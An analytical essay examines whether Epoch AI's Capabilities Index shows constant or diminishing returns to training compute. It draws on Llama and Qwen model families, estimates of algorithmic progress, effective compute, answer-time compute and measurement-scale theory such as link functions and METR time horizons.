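The steepest step in the table, from 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, starts from Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, the model whose score Epoch AI estimates least precisely, with an interval 36 points wide. If the model's true score were at the top of that interval, the gain over this first step would be 6 points per tenfold of compute instead of 32, which is less than for any later step.

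Small models are hard to place because they score near the bottom of most tests, where scores are a poor measure of capability. Guessing also keeps their scores on multiple-choice tests above zero, while the index's equation assumes that scores fall towards zero as models get weaker. The fit therefore places very weak models too high, which makes the first step look smaller than it is. Faulty questions can similarly make the last step look too small, by holding down the largest models' scores on older tests.

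Leaving out the 0.5B model lowers Qwen2.5-Coder's average gain from 17.7 to 12.7 points per tenfold of training compute. The gain still falls over the remaining steps, from 16.1 to 8.7.

Regularisation could also affect the estimates for poorly measured models. The benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero point, so in Ho and colleagues' fit only the penalty on large parameter values sets it. That penalty is smallest when the capabilities and difficulties add up to zero, so it pulls each estimate towards their average. Small models lie below that average, so the penalty raises their estimates. This would make the first step smaller and hide some of the bend, so regularisation is unlikely to have caused the bend.

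### A fixed amount of text

A family in which only the model grows may show diminishing returns that a developer who also adds text would not. Ruan and colleagues cite a common formula for a model's error in predicting text:

error = a/N^α + c/T^β + e.

Here N is the number of parameters, T is the number of training tokens, and e is the error that remains no matter how large the model is or how much text it is trained on. The other letters are constants fitted to experiments. If N grows while T stays the same, the middle term doesn't shrink, so it makes up a growing share of the error above e.

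Suppose that α and β are both 0.3 and that the first two terms both start at 1. Compute can grow tenfold either by making the model ten times as large or by making the model and the training text each √10 (about 3.2) times as large.

| | Removable error at start | After one tenfold | After two | Fall at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model grows | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 25%, then 17% |
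| Model and text both grow | 2.00 | 1.42 | 1.00 | 29%, then 29% |

If capability rises by the same amount for each equal percentage fall in removable error, returns are constant in the second row and diminishing in the first. The first row resembles a model family in which every size is trained on the same text. Returns diminish less when even the largest model has plenty of text, because the middle term is then small from the start. Holding the text fixed may explain part of the bend in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder, and to that extent the bend would be a poor guide to what happens when a developer increases both model size and training text.

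### Distillation

A developer can also bend the line through distillation, which uses the largest model in a family to train the smaller ones. The smaller models then score higher than their own training compute would explain, while the largest gets no such help. If the 8B and 70B models of Llama 3.1 had both gained 4.7 points this way, the step between them would be unchanged and the step from 70B to 405B would be too small by the amount observed. Ho and colleagues believe that Meta did not distil these models, which counts against this explanation, but developers often don't disclose such details.

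Distillation is a less convincing explanation for Qwen2.5-Coder, where the decline continues through all five steps. To produce that pattern, it would have to help the middle sizes a lot and the smallest hardly at all.

### Diminishing returns, or a change in the unit

The shrinking steps could also be real, and comparing model generations gives this view some support. Llama 2-70B has ten times the parameters of Llama 2-7B and scores 15.2 points higher. Between the 8 and 70 billion parameter models, the gain per tenfold increase in parameters was only 6.6 points in Llama 3 and 10.8 in Llama 3.1. The newer models were better at every size, but the larger ones led the smaller ones by less.

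The two later families also started higher on the index, with their 8B models at about 116 points and Llama 2-7B at 98. The gains may have shrunk because extra compute helped less, or because a point is harder to gain at 120 than at 100. Scores and model sizes alone are not enough to tell which, because larger models in a family nearly always score higher on the index too.

Together, the model-family data weakly favour a moderate fall in the index points gained per tenfold of training compute over exactly constant returns. Nearly all the evidence for a steep fall comes from the smallest Qwen model and from one step between two Llama models.

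### Other studies of model families

Ruan and colleagues used a different capability scale when they found straight lines within model families in 2024. They applied principal component analysis to eight benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. This method looks for the weighted averages of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first average accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. It gave some weight to every benchmark, so they interpreted it as general capability.

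This factor rose linearly with log compute in model families including the multilingual BLOOM and StarCoder, which specialises in code. Each family had its own slope. The finding supports Ho and colleagues because it doesn't rely on their equation or choice of tests.

But the two results cannot both hold exactly over a long range, because Ruan and colleagues' factor is a weighted average of percentages and must eventually level off, whereas the ECI has no upper limit. An S-curve is almost straight between about 20% and 80%, so a family of three to five models with scores in that range would look linear on either scale.

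A much larger experiment covers only very small models. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, used DataDecide, a collection of models in 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with each size trained on each of 25 data mixtures. Including snapshots from different points in training, there were 6,612 test-takers. They fitted an IRT model to 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks and report that ability rose linearly with log compute. The models were trained far more uniformly than those in any commercial family.

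They then used the fitted lines to predict which data mixtures would produce the best models at 1 billion parameters, and checked how many pairs of mixtures they had put in the right order. The predictions did well on most of the benchmarks. This is good evidence that the method is useful, but a weak test of whether the trend is a straight line, because the order of the mixtures would not change if ability levelled off in the same way for all of them.

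On three benchmarks, including WinoGrande, the method found no trend that helped with prediction. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the questions being nearly equal in difficulty, which makes them informative only about models whose ability is close to that level. The largest models in the experiment are smaller than almost every model in Epoch AI's table, so the result provides little evidence about returns at the scale of Llama 3.1.

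Some studies assume that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of scale. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) models each capability as a multiple of the logarithm of a model's parameter count, plus an error specific to that model and capability. With the error term, an oddity such as Llama 2-34B's low score need not be treated as an effect of size. Because this method assumes a straight line, it cannot show whether returns are constant, and neither can Ruan and colleagues' equivalent-compute estimates.

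### A line through every model

Because there are few model families, Ho and colleagues also plotted capability against log compute for all models with compute estimates, regardless of training recipe. The points lie roughly along a straight line with a slope of 0.22, or about 12 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute. The 95% interval of 0.19 to 0.24 corresponds to 10 to 13 points and is much narrower than any interval the three families can provide.

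The narrow interval is misleading because it doesn't account for a bias that Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Models with more compute also tend to be newer, so the line's slope includes some gains from better recipes, as in Denain's comparison. This probably explains why 0.22 is higher than the slope for any individual family.

Ho and colleagues tried to correct for this by including release dates in the regression. They estimated that capability rises by 0.37 raw units a year at fixed compute and that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 20-fold a year. These figures imply a slope of 0.37/ln 20, or 0.12, which is about 7 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute. They caution that the effects of compute and algorithms are hard to separate because both improved at the same time. Still, the slope nearly halves when dates are included, so the 12-point figure should not be read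 as the effect of compute alone.

The straight line also does not show that returns to compute are constant. Suppose that three tenfold increases in compute would add 10, 7 and 5 points with an unchanged training recipe, and that better recipes add 2, 5 and 7 points over the same periods. Each generation then gains 12 points, so the line is straight even though the returns to compute have halved.

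Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to 47 weaker models and used the curves to predict how 30 stronger models would score on hard tasks. Training compute predicted these scores much less accurately than the capability measure did, probably because the same amount of compute produces different amounts of capability in model families with different training recipes. Zhang and colleagues found that base models, which have not yet been further trained for use, often scored lower than other base models trained with less compute.

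### Newer families

A recent model family with several sizes and published training compute would be the best way to settle whether k is falling, but the leading developers seldom provide one. Epoch AI's table lists three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6: Sol at 161.1 points, Terra at 158.9 and Luna at 156.2. Calculating a slope from these scores would require knowing how much compute went into each version.

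Alibaba includes parameter counts in the names of its Qwen 3.5 models. The larger has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion for each token, while the smaller has 35 billion and uses 3 billion. Only the parameters in use count towards training compute, so if both models were trained on the same amount of text, the larger took about 5.7 times as much compute. The larger scores 147.2 points and the smaller 144.0, which works out to a gain of 4.3 points per tenfold increase in compute. That is close to the last step in Llama 3.1, but the two intervals overlap, and two models are too few to show whether the gains are shrinking within the family.

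Size is an even worse guide to the scores of Thinking Machines' two Inkling models from July 2026. Inkling-Small scores 150.2, while the full Inkling scores 148.7. Models with the same name are not necessarily trained the same way.

The Llama models up to Llama 3.1 and all the Qwen2.5-Coder models score below 130 on the index, while Claude Fable 5, the highest-scoring model in the September table, scores 162.5. Applying the figure of 9 points per tenfold of compute to the leading models therefore requires extrapolating by more than 30 points. It also requires extrapolating from models that learned mostly by predicting text to models that developers have also trained to reason at length.

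## Separating compute from better algorithms in the yearly trend

Unlike models within one family, record-setting models usually differ from their predecessors in compute, algorithms and data at once. Their index scores show how much capability the leading developers gain per year, but converting that into a gain per tenfold increase in compute requires further assumptions, some of which determine the answer in advance.

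### The trend in record scores

Epoch AI fitted separate straight lines to the reasoning and non-reasoning models that had the highest ECI score of their kind when they came out. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, gained 14 points a year from September 2024. Non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, dated the acceleration to April 2024, when the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15.

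Reasoning brought an immediate jump as well as a faster rise afterwards. In mid-September 2024, the reasoning line started at 137, nearly 5 points above the line for non-reasoning models, which would have needed about nine months to gain that much.

The last of the 13 records behind the reasoning line is Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5 points in June 2026. Stronger models have come out since. Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* on 9 November 2026. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that top the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

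The line, extended to mid-November 2026, reaches 168 points, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174 for the next record. Any score in that range would fit the existing trend, so one new record is unlikely to show that progress has sped up or slowed down.

### From points per year to points per tenfold

The equation for capability and compute in the previous section also applies to yearly changes:

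points per year = (points per tenfold of compute × orders of magnitude of compute per year) + points per year from better recipes.

A score that rises in a straight line over time also rises in a straight line against log compute only if compute grows by the same factor every year. Suppose that training recipes never changed, and that compute grew tenfold in one year and fivefold in the next. If the score rose 14 points each year, the gain per tenfold increase in compute would be 14 points in the first year and 20 in the second. Returns to compute would be increasing even though the score rose steadily over time.

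Because recipes change, the yearly gain of 14 points has to be divided between compute and better recipes. The three Meta families average 9.2 points per tenfold increase in compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, or 0.70 orders of magnitude, compute would contribute 6.4 of the 14 points and better recipes the other 7.6. But the 95% interval for that average runs from 3.5 to 15 points per tenfold increase, so compute could contribute anywhere from 2.4 to 10.5 points, or about a sixth to three quarters of the yearly gain.

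### Large gains without more compute

Some models score much higher than their predecessors with little or no increase in training compute. GPT-5 scores 150.0, while GPT-4.5, released five months earlier, scores 137.6. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, but GPT-5 probably used less. If it used half as much, the reduction would have lowered its score by about 3 points at the average slope, so other improvements must have added about 15.

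Grok 4 scores 146.9 and Grok 3 scores 139.1, a gain of about 8 points in three months. The two models probably used similar amounts of training compute, although this too is an outside estimate.

Both comparisons show that the yearly trend cannot be due to compute alone. But they are a poor guide to the usual speed of algorithmic progress, because they span the one-time change to models that reason at length.

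Some of the later gains from reasoning may also be temporary. In a comment on the AI Alignment Forum, Popst suggests that developers are scaling up methods that are much more expensive to scale, but from a very low starting point. Suppose reinforcement learning takes up 1% of the compute in a training run. Increasing it tenfold adds only 9% to the total. A second tenfold increase adds 83%, and a third multiplies the total by five and a half. The first two steps would look like algorithmic progress, because capability would rise while total compute less than doubled each time. The third would look like an ordinary increase in scale, even though the developer had made the same tenfold increase in reinforcement learning at every step.

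### How the Rosetta Stone paper estimates algorithmic progress

Ho and colleagues define algorithmic progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Their measure of progress is b, the quality of the recipe in the previous section's equation. After averaging k over the three Meta families, they calculate

b = C − k × ln F

for every model with a known training compute. They then measure how fast b rose over time among the most capable models, leaving out distilled ones.

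If training compute stayed the same, capability would rise by 0.297 raw units a year, or about 7 ECI points.

To express this as a saving in compute, suppose that an old model and a new one have the same capability. Then k × ln F_old + b_old = k × ln F_new + b_new, and rearranging gives

F_old/F_new = exp((b_new − b_old)/k).

One year's improvement in b is 0.297 and the average k is 0.168, so the ratio is exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. A developer could therefore match last year's model with about a sixth of the compute.

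The estimate depends heavily on which family supplies k:

| Source of k | k | Gain per year at fixed compute, raw units | In ECI points | Yearly saving in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 7.1 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 6.2 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 9.5 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

The three families together are consistent with anything from no saving to a 50-fold saving each year. The range is so wide because k affects the calculation twice. If k is lower, growth in compute accounts for less of the rise in capability, so more of it is attributed to algorithms. Each point is also worth more compute, so the same rise in b converts into a larger saving.

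The table also gives a rough growth rate for compute. Raising k from 0.12 to 0.20 lowers the yearly gain in b from 0.40 to 0.26. Since b is C minus k × ln F, this implies that ln F rose by 0.14/0.08, or 1.75, a year, so compute grew nearly sixfold a year. Because the published figures are rounded, the true factor could be from about four to eight.

Ho and colleagues also repeated the calculation using the models with the highest b at any given time, instead of those with the highest capability. This gives a faster rate of about 9× a year, with a range of 3× to 40×. The two rates can differ because a small model can have an excellent recipe without being among the most capable models.

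### When better algorithms change the slope

All these figures assume that k stays the same while b rises. Ho and colleagues say that only the uncertainty in k itself matters more than this assumption, which they lack the data to test.

If a new recipe changes k, the method counts the change as a rise or fall in b. Suppose an old recipe with a k of 0.168 and a new one with a k of 0.200 perform equally well at 10²¹ FLOP. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the new recipe is ahead by 0.032 × ln 10⁴, or 0.295 raw units, which is almost exactly the paper's estimate for a year of algorithmic progress. An analyst who kept k at 0.168 would conclude that algorithms had improved by a year's worth with no change in the returns to compute, when the whole improvement came from higher returns.

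But if k has fallen at the largest scales, as the shrinking steps in Llama 3.1 might suggest, an analyst using the older, higher k would credit too much of the frontier's progress to compute and too little to algorithms.

These possibilities also affect forecasts. Ho and colleagues extended the frontier trend in their data, 0.55 raw units a year, over three years to get a gain of 1.65 units, or about 39 ECI points. They warn that slower growth in compute could reduce this gain. If compute stopped growing and their central estimate of algorithmic progress held, the gain would be about 0.9 units, or 21 points. Even that may be too high, because researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

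### Why effective compute can make returns constant by definition

Effective compute, which combines physical compute and algorithmic gains, cannot be used to test returns to scale if the algorithmic gains are estimated from the capability index itself. The test would add up the orders of magnitude from both sources and calculate how many index points each order brought, but the way the gains were estimated would already determine the result.

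Let b₀ be the quality of some reference recipe. By the reasoning above, a recipe of quality b is worth exp((b − b₀)/k) times as much compute, so effective compute E is

E = F × exp((b − b₀)/k).

Taking logarithms and multiplying by k gives

k × ln E = k × ln F + b − b₀.

The first two terms on the right add up to C, so

C = b₀ + k × ln E.

Capability is therefore an exactly straight line against the logarithm of effective compute, with slope k, whatever the models' scores are.

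In a hypothetical case with diminishing returns, a developer makes three tenfold increases in compute without changing the recipe, and gains 10, 7 and 5 points. An analyst who doesn't know that the recipe stayed the same wrongly assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute is worth 10 points, and uses that rate to estimate the growth in effective compute from the gains.

| Actual growth in compute | Gain in points | Inferred growth in effective compute | Inferred change in algorithms | Points per effective order of magnitude |
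|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 | 10 times | none | 10 |
| 10 times | 7 | 5 times | half as efficient | 10 |
| 10 times | 5 | 3.2 times | a third as efficient | 10 |

The last column stays at 10 in every row. The diminishing returns make the algorithms seem to get worse. In real data, where algorithms are also improving, they would make algorithmic progress seem slower than it is, which would not look suspicious.

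Ho and colleagues do not use their estimate to argue that returns are constant, but others could misuse it that way. For example, they might divide the ECI gain by the number of past orders of magnitude of effective compute and treat the result as a finding about scaling.

### Using an estimate from outside the index

A real test needs an estimate of algorithmic progress from other evidence, such as experiments that train models with old and new methods. Anson Ho's best guess, described earlier, is a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Since he is first author on the Rosetta Stone paper, his guess may not be entirely independent of the index.

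The table below covers four rates of algorithmic progress from a similar range, assuming that each year training compute grows fivefold and the ECI frontier rises by 14 points.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Growth in effective compute | Orders of magnitude | ECI points per effective order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15 times | 1.18 | 12 |
| 10 times | 50 times | 1.70 | 8 |
| 16 times | 80 times | 1.90 | 7 |
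| 60 times | 300 times | 2.48 | 6 |

With fourfold growth in compute, the figure Ord uses, the first row would rise to 13 and the others would change by half a point or less. The uncertainty about algorithms affects the results far more.

If better algorithms are equivalent to more compute, a tenfold increase in effective compute should add as many points as a tenfold increase in physical compute does with a fixed recipe. The three Meta families averaged 9.2 points, which falls between the first and second rows of the table. An algorithmic gain of 6.6 times a year would match that figure exactly. This is close to the paper's sixfold estimate, but both numbers use the same k and nearly the same frontier trend, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. The interval for the Meta families, 3.5 to 15 points, covers every row of the table, so their results cannot rule out any of these rates.

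Each row also gives only an average over the whole period, but a test for diminishing returns would need separate rates of algorithmic progress for at least two periods.

If compute grew fivefold and algorithms improved threefold every year along both Epoch AI lines, each tenfold increase in effective compute added about 5 points for non-reasoning models and 12 for the reasoning models that followed, a large increase in returns. But if algorithmic progress sped up to about 110-fold a year for the reasoning models, returns stayed at 5 points. That rate seems very fast, but a smaller speed-up combined with a smaller rise in returns would also produce the reasoning models' 14 points a year. If algorithmic progress was faster still, returns fell. A steeper yearly trend is therefore compatible with constant, increasing or diminishing returns to effective compute.

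### Compute spent on answering

Training compute does not include the computation a model uses to answer questions. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and some testing software lets it work for hours. In the equation for capability, any improvement from this extra computation is included in b and so counts as algorithmic progress.

In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. In Epoch AI's table, the Instruct version, which answers directly, scores 139.0, and the Thinking version, which reasons first, scores 144.8. The difference of 5.7 points equals almost ten months of algorithmic progress at the paper's central rate. Alibaba also trained the two versions differently, so longer answers account for only part of the gap, but the Thinking version needs them to reach its score.

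OpenAI's Pro models, which spend more computation on each answer, also affect the frontier. They set five of the 13 reasoning records.

| Standard model | ECI | Pro model | ECI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.1 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 3.0 |

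The credible intervals within each pair overlap, so the growing difference may be partly noise. If the Pro models are removed from the fit and the standard versions set records instead, the trend falls only slightly, from 14.2 points a year to about 13.2. This drop does not measure the full effect of answer-time compute, because the standard models also reason at length and newer ones may do so for longer.

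The index tends to include the gains a model gets from generous test settings. Ho and colleagues used each model's highest result on a benchmark, and the ECI now takes the strongest result across settings, according to Aigazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method*. So a developer can raise a model's ECI by publishing results from a setting that uses more computation, without retraining the model.

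Testing a record-setting model can take many tokens and a lot of time. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 generated 275 million tokens on the nine evaluations of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and took an average of 45 minutes per task. It scored 65. *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* (Artificial Analysis) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 57 with 54.3 million tokens. If both results come from the same version of the index, Fable 5.2 used about five times as many tokens for a lead of 8 points. It is unclear how much of that lead it would keep if it used only as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra.

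### What larger budgets change

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested how benchmark results depend on the compute allowed for each answer. Most of the team works at the UK's AI Security Institute. Their main experiment compared three generations of Anthropic's Opus models and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in programming, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They also used existing results from two cybersecurity tests.

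All six models in the main experiment ran on the same software and could use between 5 million and 30 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark. The usual limits are much lower, such as about 1 million tokens for FrontierMath and 64,000 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. When a model's working history became too long, the software replaced older parts with a summary. Models could also submit up to 999 answers, but they received feedback on whether each answer was right in only one of the experiment's two versions.

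Larger budgets substantially improved results on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam, the cybersecurity tests and TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that fixed-budget tests may increasingly understate what the newest models can do.

The finding complicates any estimate of returns to training. Suppose an older model scores 30% with a small budget and 35% with a large one, while a newer model scores 40% and 60%. In log-odds, the newer model leads by 0.44 at the small budget and 1.02 at the large one. Comparing the older model at the small budget with the newer one at the large budget gives a difference of 1.25. The estimated gain from the same pair of training runs could therefore vary nearly threefold depending on the budgets.

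The ECI could therefore be wrong in either direction. Benchmarks with tight limits hold back new models more than old ones, so the yearly trend understates growth in what models can achieve. But when testers give new models larger budgets than old ones had, the trend overstates improvements in training. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at matched budgets over a wide range, which would remove the second problem and greatly reduce the first.

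Their own scores should not be read as ordinary benchmark results, because the FrontierMath part used only 12 problems and a model that is told whether each answer is correct can keep guessing, which an exam would not allow. Still, the version without feedback shows what models can do when they must judge their own work, and repeated submissions improved results on all five main benchmarks.

### The missing compute figures for 2026

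Ho and colleagues' data end in November 2025. Extending their calculation would require the training compute of later record-setting models, including GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5, but there are no known public estimates for the closed models that set the records in 2026. Without F, nobody can calculate b for these models or check whether k has changed.

The record rose by 7.4 points from GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The index scores fit three cases equally well. If Anthropic used about six times as much training compute as OpenAI, the average slope would account for the whole gain without any better algorithms. If the two models used the same amount, compute would account for none of it. If Anthropic used a hundred times as much, either returns to compute would have to be far below the Meta average or the recipe would have to be worse.

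Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, are a partial substitute. Outsiders can estimate their training compute if the developer reports the amount of training text. Moonshot's Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models in Epoch AI's September data, scores 157.3, about 5 points below Claude Fable 5. But Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than others do, so these models' scores may overstate their capabilities. Some open models are also distilled from other models, which makes their own training compute misleading.

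## Whether equal steps on the index are equal steps in capability

A gain of about 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute is evidence about returns only if a point represents the same amount of capability everywhere on the index. If a point represents more capability at 120 than at 90, the shrinking steps in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder families may not reflect diminishing returns.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

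In 1946, the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens classified scales by what their numbers mean. Temperature illustrates the three kinds that matter here.

Suppose someone grades days as 1 for cold, 2 for mild and 3 for hot. The grades form an ordinal scale, on which only the order means anything. A day graded 3 was hotter than a day graded 2, but the step from 1 to 2 may be a much bigger change in temperature than the step from 2 to 3.

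Celsius is an interval scale, so equal differences in the number mean equal differences in temperature. Warming from 10°C to 20°C is the same change as warming from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C is only the freezing point of water. A ratio scale, such as kelvin, also has a true zero. 10°C is 283 K and 20°C is 293 K, so 20°C is only 3.5% hotter.

*Measurement theory* defines each kind of scale by the changes it can undergo without losing its meaning. According to *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an interval scale allows any change of the form ax + b where a is positive, such as the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. An ordinal scale allows any change that keeps the values in the same order.

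The ECI is not a ratio scale. GPT-5 scored 2.65 on the original raw scale and scores 150 on the current one, so it makes no sense to call it 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores 130. It is harder to say whether the ECI is an interval scale or only an ordinal one.

The two anchor models don't establish whether equal steps on the index are equal steps in capability. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer can give the same readings at two marked temperatures and different readings in between, because neither liquid expands perfectly evenly. Gregory Lewis (2026) compares today's AI measures to early thermometers of this kind in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. Physicists eventually had a theory of heat they could use to work out which thermometer to correct, but there is no such theory of AI capability.

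### Why constant returns need equal intervals

Suppose three models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3. Each step is 1, so returns are constant. Squaring the numbers gives 1, 4 and 9, with steps of 3 and 5, so returns are increasing. Taking square roots gives 1, 1.41 and 1.73, with steps of 0.41 and 0.32, so returns are diminishing. All three versions rank the models in the same order.

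Benchmark scores cannot show which version of the ability scale is right. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) explains that an IRT model fits the data equally well after any strictly increasing change to the scale, as long as the analyst changes the description of the questions to match.

The ECI's own equation shows how this works. Replace each capability C with C* = exp(C) and each difficulty D with D* = exp(D). The predicted score is then

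1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D))) = C*^α/(C*^α + D*^α).

For example, a model with C = 2 on a test with D = 1 and a slope of 1 should score 73%. On the new scale, C*, the model is at 7.39 and the test at 2.72, and the predicted score is still 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72) = 73%. Every other prediction is also unchanged, so no benchmark result could favour one scale over the other. But if a developer's successive models score 1, 2 and 3 on the C scale, their gains on the C* scale are 4.7 and then 12.7.

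### The same models in points and in minutes

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, is a real example of such a change of scale. Ho and colleagues wanted a more intuitive unit than their own, so they fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the models for which METR had results and keeping the rest to check the fit. They found

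time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58),

with an R² of 0.85. If the result is in minutes, the formula gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. Most individual benchmarks predicted the horizon less well, with a median R² of 0.62 among the 18 that had enough data.

At the mean compute slope, a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.39 raw units, which multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.387), or about 4.2. Starting from GPT-4's level and keeping the recipe fixed, three such increases would look like this:

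| Compute | Capability, raw units | Gain | Time horizon | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.60 | | 4 minutes | |
| 10 times | 1.99 | 0.39 | 16 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 100 times | 2.37 | 0.39 | 65 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 1,000 times | 2.76 | 0.39 | 272 minutes | 207 minutes |

Returns are constant in index units but increase steeply in minutes. Even if each gain on the index were a fifth smaller than the one before, the gains in minutes would still grow, from 12 to 33 to 73.

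The choice of unit can also reverse a finding from real models. Across the Qwen2.5-Coder models, the gain in ECI points per tenfold increase in compute fell at every step. Converting their ECI scores to time horizons with the same formula makes the gain rise instead.

| Step in billions of parameters | ECI points per tenfold | Seconds of time horizon per tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 31.6 | 13 |
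| 1.5 to 3 | 16.1 | 25 |
| 3 to 7 | 14.9 | 52 |
| 7 to 14 | 11.1 | 77 |
| 14 to 32 | 8.7 | 98 |

For Llama 3.1, the gain falls from 10.8 to 4.6 points on the index but rises slightly, from 3.4 to 3.8 minutes, when measured as a time horizon. These horizons are extrapolated, because most of the models are far weaker than those for which the formula works well. But the bend that looked like moderate evidence of diminishing returns appears only on some scales.

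### Whether minutes are the better unit

A minute of human working time seems more concrete than an ECI point. However, Lewis points out that METR's method is itself close to IRT. It models the chance of success as

logistic(α × (log h − log t)),

where t is the time a person needs for the task and h is the model's horizon. So log h plays the part of capability and log t the part of difficulty, and the horizon is the exponential of an IRT ability. He concludes that the straight line of the ECI and the steep curve of the time horizon are essentially the same picture on different axes.

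He accepts that the good fit is still an empirical finding, because people's working times come from separate measurements. But he suggests that the exponential describes people more than AI. If the time a person needs grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, steady gains in ability will make horizons grow exponentially. Studies of human test-takers support that assumption about working times. METR also found that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as its usual testers on tasks from maintaining METR's code, so a task that takes one person an hour may take another ten hours.

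Treating minutes as equal steps in capability also leads to odd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 one of 719, so a single version update would have added more capability than all earlier AI research put together. Lewis admits that this may be a cheap shot, because estimates this high are very uncertain and the update adds much less on METR's stricter 80% horizon. Still, it makes minutes hard to defend as equal steps. That doesn't show that ECI points are equal steps, because there are many other possible scales.

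### Equally "impressive" steps

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. It says other things people care about, such as METR's time horizon, need not be linear in ECI points. It considers the size of a slope meaningless on its own but treats a change in slope as a sign of faster or slower progress.

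This last claim depends on equal intervals. If the record rises by 8 points a year at first and 15 points a year later, the later points are also higher up the index. Calling this an acceleration assumes that a point high on the index represents about as much capability as a point lower down.

Impressiveness is hard to measure, but one comparison goes against Epoch AI's claim. When Ho and colleagues included older data, an early version of GPT-3 scored 1.01 raw units, GPT-4 scored 1.62 and GPT-5 scored 2.61. The jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 60% larger than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, yet many people found it less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many notable models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second jump less striking, and that scores for the oldest models are unreliable.

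Both explanations are plausible. But if the timing of releases can change how impressive a jump feels, people's impressions are a poor check on the scale. Lewis argues, more simply, that the spacing comes from modelling assumptions and that there was never a reason to expect it to match anyone's impressions.

### How the link function sets the distances

Lewis's argument starts with two imperfect relationships, one between a test score and the skill the test measures, and another between that skill and what people really want to know about. Rankings can still be correct despite these imperfections. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths. But nobody would call the first pupil 50% better, or use the two-mark difference to say how much better. Comparing the sizes of differences requires both relationships to be almost exact.

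In the ECI, a logistic link function relates score to capability. On a test with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% is a gain of 1 unit of capability, and going from 27% to 88% is a gain of 3. Lewis compares this to traditional IQ tests, whose makers rank people by raw score and then spread the ranks along a bell curve. The makers chose to make the gap between IQs of 85 and 100 equal to the gap between 130 and 145.

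The curve used to convert test scores to capability can determine whether returns to compute look constant. Suppose four models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on one test. The table converts these scores to capability with four curves, each scaled so that the gain from the first model to the second is 1.

| Link function | First gain | Second gain | Third gain |
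|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic: 1/(1 + exp(−x)) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Straight line | 1 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| S-curve that reaches the top quickly: 1 − exp(−exp(x)) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| S-curve that rises from the bottom quickly: exp(−exp(−x)) | 1 | 1.14 | 1.21 |

The logistic curve gives constant returns, the next two curves give diminishing returns, and the last gives increasing returns.

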